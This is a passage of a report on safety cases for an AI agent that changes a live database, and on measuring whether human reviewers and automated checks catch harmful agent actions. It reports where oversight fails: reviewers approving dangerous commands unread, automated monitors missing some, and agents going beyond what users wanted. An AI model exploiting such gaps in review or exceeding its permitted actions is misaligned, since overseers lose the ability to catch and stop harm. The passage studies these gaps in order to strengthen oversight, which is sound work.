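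The team correctly identified 102 relevant defeaters, and the CERN experts identified six more that the team had missed or misjudged. Viger and colleagues therefore report that the team found 94% of the 108. But the 108 exclude any doubt that occurred to neither group. The experts were reviewing a finished argument, which may have steered them towards the doubts it already contained. CERN may also have known about a risk without publishing the details.

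The case does show how a doubt can expose a dependence on something outside the part of the system being discussed. One claim was that certain components would safely absorb stray particles. A defeater to this claim was that they might not if the beam was abnormal, and another subsystem was responsible for keeping the beam normal. The team found six such links between branches of the argument, all beneath defeaters. The database agent's dependence on the engineer is the same kind of link. However, the engineers also met regularly to compare their branches, and the meetings may have revealed some of the six links without the notation.

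Practitioners use defeaters. For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases. The methods the interviewees mentioned most were peer review, defeaters and checklists, and they complained of extra work, poor guidance and subjective results. The researchers recruited the interviewees through their own professional networks, and interviews can show that people like a method but not that it finds what they would otherwise miss.

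### Language models as generators of defeaters

The early experiments used models that are now several generations old, so their success rates are mainly of historical interest. Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues (2024) put 22 questions about eliminative argumentation to OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases*. Two researchers rated the answers from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (incorrect), and the average was 1.40. But these were questions such as "What are the different types of defeaters?" and requests for a made-up claim with a defeater, so a model could do well on them and still be unable to find a flaw in a real argument.

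Viger, Murphy and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing that in *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*. They generated 171 defeaters for two industrial cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and the other for the CERN system. The people who had developed each case confirmed 25% of the defeaters as reasonable doubts or errors. Reviewing them all could still be worthwhile if poor suggestions are quick to dismiss. At five minutes per defeater, which is an assumed figure, a reviewer would spend about 14 hours to find 43 useful ones, or 20 minutes for each.

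In a later talk with the same title, Viger (2025) reported a study in which eight practitioners used the method while developing assurance cases. They added about 32% of the generated defeaters to their cases. About 30% of the defeaters identified in the study came only from the model, and about 23% only from people. This suggests that each can find defeaters the other misses, but the sample was small, and adding a defeater to a case does not prove that it mattered.

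*Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Lehman, 2025), a paper by two NASA researchers, surveyed 14 works and concluded that none had demonstrated that LLMs were effective. In one experiment, a model received 58 propositions from an argument about the Large Hadron Collider and fully matched more than half of the defeaters that people had listed. The model might have seen the published examples in its training data. This type of test also gives a model credit for repeating doubts that people already had, although the purpose of using one is to find doubts they missed.

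Graydon and Lehman also ask what baseline a model should be compared with. If models learn common patterns of doubt, people might do as well with a checklist of those patterns. They further question whether listing defeaters adds anything to ordinary hazard analysis, since many published defeaters, such as a power failure, are simply causes of accidents. The same could be said of "Unless the engineer approves a harmful change", which an STPA analyst would list as an unsafe control action.

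These objections concern how researchers design the tests, so they still apply when the models improve. For hidden premises, a more relevant test would give a current model the database company's original argument, with no mention of the engineer, and check whether it generated a question about who else had helped to prevent data loss. It might well do so, since people commonly approve changes to live databases. But it would have no information that one of the company's engineers approves requests from a phone on the train unless somebody had written that down.

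Someone also has to judge the output. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, reanalysed the ratings that two experts had given the 171 defeaters. The experts had scored each one from 0 to 2 on what the flaw was, where it was and why it mattered. To measure their agreement, Rohlinger and colleagues used Cohen's kappa:

**κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)**

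A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. When the two experts rated the reasons given in the cruise control defeaters, they agreed on 42 out of 75, or 56%. Both gave most of these defeaters the top score, so chance alone would have produced about 57% agreement, and kappa was −0.024. The highest kappa for any part of the ratings was 0.442.

Rohlinger and colleagues then trained software to rate defeaters, using the ones the experts had agreed on. It reproduced human ratings fairly well. That makes it more consistent than a pair of experts, but it doesn't show that the doubts it rates highly are real. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) proposes using language models to review whole GSN cases, guided by formal rules. If those rules only describe the notation, a model that applied them perfectly would still approve the database company's original diagram, which leaves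 out the engineer.

### Comparing STPA with older methods

Fault tree analysis works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Failure mode and effects analysis works forwards from the ways each component could fail to the effects. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) compared both with STPA in a controlled experiment in which 21 students applied the methods to train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision avoidance system. The students found a wider range of safety requirements with STPA, but it took longer for those new to it.

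Those were software requirements, so the experiment does not show that STPA is better at finding premises about people. Sulaman and colleagues (2019) compared STPA with failure mode and effects analysis on one forward collision avoidance system for cars and got similar results.

STPA may do better with a human reviewer because it requires analysts to draw every controller and ask what each one knows. A fault tree can include "engineer approves a harmful change", but the method doesn't require the analyst to consider it. This expectation is based on how the methods work, and neither comparison tested it. The drinking water plant adopted 14 of the warning signs suggested by an extension of STPA, which is encouraging, but nobody tried a second method there.

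### Why a calculated confidence score does not help

An organisation could try to replace these judgements with a calculation of how confident it should be in its safety case. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve proposals for doing so, most of which used probability or related theories of belief. They reproduced the proposers' own examples for ten of them, then looked for similar arguments that would produce an implausible answer, and found such counterexamples for nine of the twelve. Only two of the proposals came with any empirical assessment, and the rest relied on an example that gave a plausible result.

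One of the proposals calculates confidence in a claim as a weighted average of the confidence in whatever supports it. Suppose the database company did this with ten equally weighted premises, and had 0.99 confidence in nine of them and 0.10 in the tenth, which is that an engineer recognises harmful changes. The average would be about 0.90, even though the argument fails unless the tenth premise is true. Leaving that premise out would raise the score to 0.99, so an author can get a higher score by omitting the premise that an assessor most needs to see.

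Other formulas would handle the weak premise better. Multiplying the ten figures, for example, gives about 0.09. But omitting the weak premise would again raise the score, to about 0.91, because no formula can account for a premise that nobody has entered. Graydon and Holloway concluded that these techniques need further validation before anyone recommends using them to help decide whether to put a critical system into service.

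### When to stop adding premises

Someone could object that the search for hidden premises has no end. Lewis Carroll, the author of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and also a logician, made a puzzle of this in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895). His example came from geometry, but the database company's argument works just as well:

- **A:** An engineer stops every harmful live change.
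- **B:** This live change is harmful.
- **Z:** An engineer stops this change.

Carroll's Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z. Achilles replies that anyone who accepts A and B must accept Z. The Tortoise asks him to write that down as a further premise, C: "If A and B are true, Z must be true." The Tortoise then accepts C as well, but still not Z, and asks for D: "If A and B and C are true, Z must be true." The Tortoise can ask for another premise however many Achilles adds.

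The usual answer to Carroll's Tortoise is that he treats a rule of inference as a premise. Writing the rule down as another premise, C, only creates a need for another rule. C can go unstated, because no argument could persuade someone who truly doubted it. But "an engineer reads each change" is a claim about a workplace, and it can be false while the rules of logic stay the same.

This solves the logical regress but leaves a practical one, because the argument also depends on many facts about the workplace. For example, the engineer has to be awake, able to read the language on the screen and looking at the right database. A list of every such fact would be too long to use. A reasonable stopping rule is to **write down a premise if it could plausibly fail and its failure would change the decision.** This resembles the rule for turning a GSN assumption into a goal, but it applies earlier,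 when the author is deciding whether to mention the premise at all.

Under this rule, the company can leave out "The engineer's monitor works", because if it fails, the engineer cannot approve anything and the change waits. The company should include "The engineer is looking at the right database" if the same screen shows both a test copy and the live database. Whether to include "The engineer does not want to cause damage" depends on what the company is using the case to decide. The premise matters much more if the company needs to rule out sabotage than if it is only worried about the agent's mistakes.

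Some premises pass the test even though nobody can gather evidence for them. The conclusion of the Swiss waste argument is that the site will meet its safety requirements for at least ten million years. This rests on the assumption that people who might disturb the waste will have only today's technology or "moderate developments thereof". Greenwell and colleagues found it hard to imagine how to avoid this assumption, but it could easily be wrong. Stating it at least lets decision-makers see what they are accepting.

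Deciding what "could plausibly fail" takes judgement, so the rule's usefulness depends on the person applying it. Eliminative argumentation has an "Assumed OK" marker, which Shahandashti and colleagues say means that a doubt needs no further argument because its resolution is considered obvious. The database company could easily have given the engineer's review this label. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that human judgement about assumptions is fallible and prone to confirmation bias.

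Whoever writes the safety case should therefore not decide alone which premises to list. The engineer who approves the changes knows how review works on a busy afternoon, and an outside assessor has less reason to want a short list. Since Greenwell's two reviewers each missed omissions that they later agreed were there, it makes sense to keep a premise if either the engineer or the assessor thinks it could fail, and to discuss it before removing it.

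The company should also record what it leaves out. According to the Swiss argument, a panel of experts had chosen which uncertain scenarios to consider. Greenwell and colleagues thought the argument should have listed some of the rejected scenarios and why they were rejected. Gohar and colleagues also want a documented reason whenever someone dismisses a defeater. An assessor can then disagree with a particular decision to leave a premise out, which is impossible if there is no record of it.

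### What each technique is likely to catch and miss

The studies do not measure the three techniques against one another, so this comparison rests mostly on how they work:

| Technique | Most likely to catch at the database company | Least likely to catch |
|---|---|---|
| Goal Structuring Notation | A review that the argument mentions without supporting, such as the word "supervised" in a strategy | An engineer whom the argument never mentions |
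| Eliminative argumentation | A reason why good evidence might mislead, such as approvals that engineers gave without understanding the command | A safeguard so familiar that nobody thinks to doubt it |
| STPA | A person missing from the argument, or one who lacks information, such as an engineer who sees only the agent's summary | How often the engineer misses a harmful change |

The company's original argument did not mention the engineer, so STPA would probably have helped most at the start. Once the engineer was in the diagram, listing doubts about the approval log would have been a better way to find out what the log did not prove.

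All three techniques depend on what people know and are willing to say. If an engineer has started approving requests without reading them and does not admit it, the company could complete a control diagram, a list of defeaters and a GSN argument without discovering it, and would have to test the engineer to find out.

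## Measuring whether people check and noticing when they stop

The database company needs a different measurement for each part of the human-review premise. It can measure coverage by checking its logs to see which changes reached the engineer in time. It can measure recognition by planting harmful commands among ordinary requests and counting how many the engineer spots. It can test effective stop by running timed drills to see whether a refusal or stop order works. The company has to keep measuring after it finishes the safety case, because the engineer may become less careful over time.

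### How to measure each part

Comparing the database's log with the approval records gives a first estimate of coverage. Suppose the database ran 600 live changes last month, and 570 of them have an approval dated before they ran (invented figures, like all those about this company). By this estimate, the engineer reviewed 95% of the changes. But the 30 that bypassed review might include every harmful one, so somebody should read them. Many teams may lack the records for this comparison. Wu, Wermke and colleagues found in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) that only 20% of 203 developers who use coding agents said they logged or audited the agents' actions.

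Planting known faults to measure whether people notice them is an established practice in other fields. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) gives two American examples. The Transportation Security Administration projects images of fake weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray displays, and clinical laboratories must process samples without knowing the correct results.

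Planting more commands makes the estimate more precise. If the engineer catches 21 out of 30, the estimate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 52% to 83%. With 300 commands and the same catch rate, the interval would narrow to about 65–75%. However, an engineer who sees several planted commands a day will start to expect them. In the earlier example, 12 of the year's 7,300 live changes were harmful. Planting one command a week would keep harmful-looking requests below 1% of the total, but it would take more than half a year to reach 30. Pistillo and colleagues also warn that these tests probably overstate real-world detection, because people behave differently when they suspect a test.

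To measure effective stop, the company should time the whole process, including what happens after somebody notices the problem. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which an automated monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another 2.5 hours. A company that measured only the time until somebody looked would have recorded 18 minutes.

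The database company could start a long, harmless job on a copy of the database, raise an alert at an unannounced time, and record when the job stops. It should report the slowest result as well as the average. If nine drills take 2 minutes and one takes 3 hours because the engineer is in a meeting, the average is about 20 minutes, which is far from every actual result.

### Why an approval count proves little

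If 12 of the 7,300 changes reviewed in a year are harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.8% of all changes and a reviewer who never reads anything approves 100%, so their approval logs differ in only 12 entries.

Real approval rates are also hard to interpret. Users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave the figure as 93%. Anthropic suspects that many users click without reading, but it acknowledges that most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, and either would lead to a high approval rate.

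The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. This suggests that people do object when they have something substantial to read and a real choice to make. But many may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because they spotted a danger, so the 39% does not measure how well people recognize danger either.

### What reviewers caught in experiments

Anthropic tested directly whether people recognize dangerous commands by hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approving the prompt never ran the command, and the database company could use the same method to plant commands safely in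 its live approval queue.

The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. They worked in an environment built for the study, so they had much less to lose than an engineer protecting a real database. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it published to explain why it was making automatic checks the default. If the database engineer performed like the testers, the share of harmful changes stopped would be 0.9 × 0.136 × 0.95, or about 12%, instead of 60%.

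Anthropic's auto mode, an automated check, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 it missed, so adding them as a second check would have raised the share blocked by about half a percentage point. This is some evidence for the earlier concern that an AI filter and a human reviewer may miss the same things. The programmer Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agreed that asking people to approve every few steps does not produce safe behaviour, but pointed out that auto mode still let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

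A reviewer with more time may do better. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete short Python tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks missed, and participants knew the checks covered only basic functions. They found and fixed 28 of 71 of these defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking the database engineer "Are you sure?" would probably not help much.

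Most participants who missed a defect had made some effort to look for it. In 65 of the 71 cases they did more than run the supplied checks, but often they only reran an example or asked the agent to check its own work. One program was supposed to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds. Testing a charge with an equal refund would have exposed this defect, because the total should be zero, but testing a cancelled charge would not. In 35 cases participants produced evidence that revealed the defect, but in five of those they did not realise what it meant.

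Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the difference may be time spent fixing the defect, so it does not prove that longer reviews are better. The database company could still use review times to spot extreme cases. An engineer who approves a 40-line command in two seconds has not read it. A two-minute review time doesn't show that the engineer read the command, because they may have been answering an email.

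Reviewers can improve. After three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their solutions had performed, and the share of hidden defects resolved rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Participants did extra checks equally often in both rounds, but in the second they were better at recognising what those checks revealed. Practice could also explain some of the improvement. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects immediately after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between, so the benefit of seeing a failure may be fragile. Only six people contributed to the second figure.

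The database company could apply this by telling engineers promptly which planted commands they missed and what should have alerted them. It should not rely on one alarming incident to keep them careful for a year.

Improving the approval screen may help less than its designers expect. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that operates a web browser. In the first, one person read in the agent's log that it had added three items to a shopping cart and believed it, but the cart contained only two. The researchers later built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and they were more confident when they missed an error. With 12 people, the study could easily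 have missed a modest improvement in accuracy. But the result is a good reason to judge a new approval screen by how many planted faults people catch, rather than by their speed or confidence.

A person can also be useful without catching most of the errors. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) reports on three experiments that a person ran with a team of AI agents. The person detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors that the subordinate agents introduced, and the agents caught many of the rest themselves. The agents often diagnosed problems through code and logs, while the person checked whether the results made physical sense. The database company might likewise get more from an engineer who knows which customers should exist than from one who rereads the command's syntax.

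### What developers do at work

Usage data cover many more people than the experiments but rarely show whether a review was any good. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, compared with more than 40% for people with about 750 sessions. But more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

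Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise as they gain experience, from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, so a fall in approvals does not by itself show a fall in attention. However, users most often interrupted to give the agent missing technical information or correct it (32%), or because it was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). An engineer who is good at noticing that an agent has gone off track can still be too late to stop a deletion that takes a second.

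Anthropic also analysed almost a million actions by agents that its customers had built. Claude classified 73% of the actions as having a person involved in some way and only 0.8% as irreversible. Human involvement was lower for the most complex tasks (67%) than for the simplest (87%). The true figures could be higher or lower, because Claude may have misclassified some actions and Anthropic could not see reviews outside its own systems.

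Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission prompts or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts bypassed. A safety case that assumes a person approves each command would be wrong for those sessions from the start.

Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those where users approved actions manually, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment with planted commands, because users were not randomly assigned to the two modes and may have used them for different kinds of work, and because an AI model graded the harm.

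The survey by Wu and colleagues shows why a company should test the exact kind of review its safety case relies on. They asked about seven types of action, such as running destructive commands and reading files that contain secrets, and 64% of developers often approved at least one type without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was 61%, not significantly different from the 67% among everyone else. The database company therefore cannot assume that an engineer known for thorough code review also reads the agent's commands.

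Knowing about the risks did not seem to make people more careful. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since people who use agents more may both hear about more problems and approve more actions. Developers who inspected "diffs", which show what changed in the code, less often approved four of the seven types of action without close review. This fits the idea that reviewers need something concrete to look at, although careful people may also be more likely to inspect diffs.

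These were developers' own accounts, and the sample was not representative. Wu and colleagues kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing incomplete, duplicate, rushed and suspicious ones. Some of the approvals may have been sensible, for example if the agent was working on a disposable copy.

### More work for the same reviewers

By November 2026, Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, according to Pistillo and colleagues. Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI's research organisation, agents did 5.7 workdays of work for every workday by humans.

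These figures measure who does the work, not who checks it. In Anthropic's classification, an AI "leads" a task when it does most of the work from a general request while people supervise, correct and approve the results. A reviewer may also need less time per change if the changes are better or the automatic tests are stronger. The volume of work is therefore a reason to measure review, but not evidence that review has failed.

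Safety alerts give a more direct comparison. In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic was reading about one full transcript for every 500 flags. Pistillo and colleagues report that people later read about 50 of roughly 100,000 flagged transcripts a week, or one in 2,000. But the flags may have increased because Anthropic monitored more of its agents' work, which would be an improvement. AI filters also remove many false alarms before a person sees anything, so whether 50 is enough depends on what those filters discard. Pistillo and colleagues say that nobody has published a test of the human reviewers who handle such alerts at AI companies.

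A sudden increase in flags is a clearer problem. If an incident produced 5,000 flags that needed human review and reviewers could handle only 50 a week, the backlog would take almost two years to clear. Pistillo and colleagues accept that reviewers could speed up in an emergency, but a company needs a drill to find out by how much.

More requests can also make each review worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) describes a reviewer's attention as limited, so every routine action sent for approval leaves less for dangerous ones. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment fits this account. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce. The database company should therefore record how many requests an engineer has already handled when a planted command appears. If engineers recognize a smaller share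 of planted commands after the thirtieth request of a shift, the company can limit shifts to 30 requests.

### Turning the premise into a condition

A measurement protects the safety case only if a bad result changes something. The company can arrange this by recording, for each part of the premise, who is responsible for it, what they measure, what result is acceptable, and which claims lapse if the result is worse.

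UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving cars and other autonomous products, uses the term "safety performance indicator" for this kind of measure. Unlike an ordinary performance statistic, such as an average approval time of 40 seconds, it has a threshold and is tied to a particular claim in the safety case. For example, the claim might be that at least 90% of harmful changes reach an engineer before they run. If fewer do, the claims that depend on it lose their support. Leveson's leading indicators serve a similar purpose, but they concern the assumptions behind a design, whether or not it has a safety case.

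The threshold should come from the top claim. Suppose the company has weakened its claim to "The agent causes at most three unrecoverable losses in ten years, on average." The agent proposes 12 destructive changes a year, or 120 in ten years, and backups fail to recover the data after 5% of the changes the engineer doesn't stop. If the engineer stopped no changes, there would be six unrecoverable losses on average. The engineer therefore has to stop at least half of the changes, which gives a threshold of 0.5. With coverage of 0.9, recognition of 0.7 and effective stop of 0.95, the engineer stops about 0.60 of them, so the expected number of losses is 2.4.

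The company can then set a minimum for each part. If the other two values stay the same, recognition must be at least 0.5 ÷ (0.9 × 0.95), or about 0.58. Similar calculations give minimums of about 0.75 for coverage and 0.79 for effective stop.

| Part | Owner | Measure | Minimum | Claim that lapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Database manager | Nightly comparison of logs, and a monthly test with harmful commands on a copy | 0.75 | Harmful changes reach an engineer in time |
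| Recognition | Head of engineering | One planted command a week | 0.58 | Engineers recognise harmful changes |
| Effective stop | Operations manager | Monthly unannounced drill | 0.79 | Refusals and stop orders work |

Meeting all three minimums is not enough, because 0.75 × 0.58 × 0.79 is only about 0.34. The company also has to check the product against 0.5 each time it updates a value.

Small samples will cause false alarms. With one planted command a week, an engineer who recognises 70% of harmful commands on average has about a 17% chance of catching 7 or fewer out of 13 in a quarter, which would be below the minimum. The company could respond by planting more commands over the next fortnight and adding a second reviewer in the meantime, instead of immediately rewriting the safety case. It should also decide in advance that a missing result counts as a failure, because otherwise the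 easiest way to keep a claim in the safety case would be to stop measuring.

A safety case updated with live data in this way is called a dynamic assurance case. *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Diemert, 2026) presents Certus, a method for assessing how far to trust one. People express their belief in a claim in words, such as "very high", and write rules for how belief in the lower claims affects belief in the claims above them. A rule can depend on an indicator, so belief in "Engineers recognise harmful changes" could fall automatically when engineers catch too few planted commands. Before deployment, the organisation sets criteria for going ahead. During operation, it monitors its belief in the claims and decides how to respond when that belief falls too low.

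Diemert evaluated Certus through technical analyses and a case study, which don't show that organisations using it notice failed premises sooner. Certus would still help a company that states its premise of human review and measures it every month, but leaves the safety case unchanged when the result gets worse.

### When "low-risk" commands no longer need approval

The database company now decides to let its agent run "low-risk" commands without approval. These include correcting addresses, merging duplicate records and clearing expired ones, and they make up 14 of the 20 live changes each day. The engineer has approved every such command for three months without finding a problem.

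Relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable is reasonable in principle, but three months of approvals are weak evidence of reliability. The company should have had somebody closely examine a random sample of the agent's proposals, and tested whether the engineer would have objected to a bad one.

It later finds that 40% of the agent's harmful changes were among these commands, so coverage falls from 0.9 to 0.5, and the share of harmful changes stopped falls from about 0.60 to 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.95, or about 0.33. If the low-risk commands had really been harmless, coverage would have stayed at 0.9, even though the engineer was reviewing 70% fewer changes. The label was based on what a command was for rather than how much damage it could do. Merging duplicates, for example, is routine but does harm when the filter matches two different people.

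Better reviewing cannot make up for this. Even if the engineer recognised every harmful command that arrived, the share stopped would be 0.475, still below the threshold of 0.5.

The effects on the safety case are as follows:

- **"An engineer reviews each live change before it takes effect" is false** from the moment the new rule starts. Nobody needs to measure anything to know this.
- **"The database rejects any live change without an approval record" is also false**, because the company had to switch off that protection for low-risk commands.
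- **"Harmful changes reach an engineer in time" lapses**, because coverage of 0.5 is below the minimum of 0.75.
- **The year without data loss no longer supports the top claim**, because the conditions that produced it have changed.
- **The top claim fails on the company's own figures.** The expected number of unrecoverable losses in ten years rises from 2.4 to 4.0, and the limit is three.

The claims that the agent passed its tests and that refusals work are unaffected. The claim about recognition needs a new test because the engineer now sees a different mix of commands. Recognition might improve with only six requests a day.

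The company has three main options, or it could combine them:

| Option | Share of harmful changes stopped | Expected losses in ten years | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore review | 0.60 | 2.4 | The engineer still recognises 70% of harmful changes at 20 requests a day |
| Add a technical limit | 0.73 | 1.6 | The limit blocks 80% of the harmful commands that skip review |
| Narrow the claim | 0.33 | 4.0 | Everyone who relies on the claim knows what it no longer covers |

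Restoring review is the quickest option, because the engineer and the approval screen are already there. But it brings back the workload that probably led the company to relax the rule, and a resentful engineer might approve the 14 extra requests without reading them. The company would then regain its old coverage but lose recognition.

A technical limit could be a database rule that lets unapproved commands change no more than 50 rows a day in total. If the limit applied to each command instead, an agent could delete 5,000 rows with 100 commands. In this example, 50 of every 100 harmful changes skip review. The limit would stop 40 of those, in addition to the 33 that the engineer stops. Fatigue would not weaken it, but it would miss a small change that destroyed something important, such as the only record of a customer's consent.

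An AI could also check unapproved commands, but that check needs its own evidence. Anthropic's automated check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, which would include many changes to a live customer database.

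Narrowing the claim takes the least work. The company could write "The agent causes at most three unrecoverable losses in ten years through changes that an engineer reviews." This is easy to satisfy, since fewer reviewed changes means fewer losses among them, but customers' data would be no safer. Narrowing is reasonable only if somebody with the authority to accept the remaining risk does so knowingly. A manager who reads only the number three would not realise that most of the expected losses now come from changes outside the claim.

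The top claim has already failed, so the company should restore review the same day and build the limit while review is in place. Once the limit has passed its tests on a copy of the database, the company can stop asking the engineer to approve the commands the limit covers. The safety case would then rely on the limit for those commands and on the engineer for the rest, with a separate owner and threshold for each.
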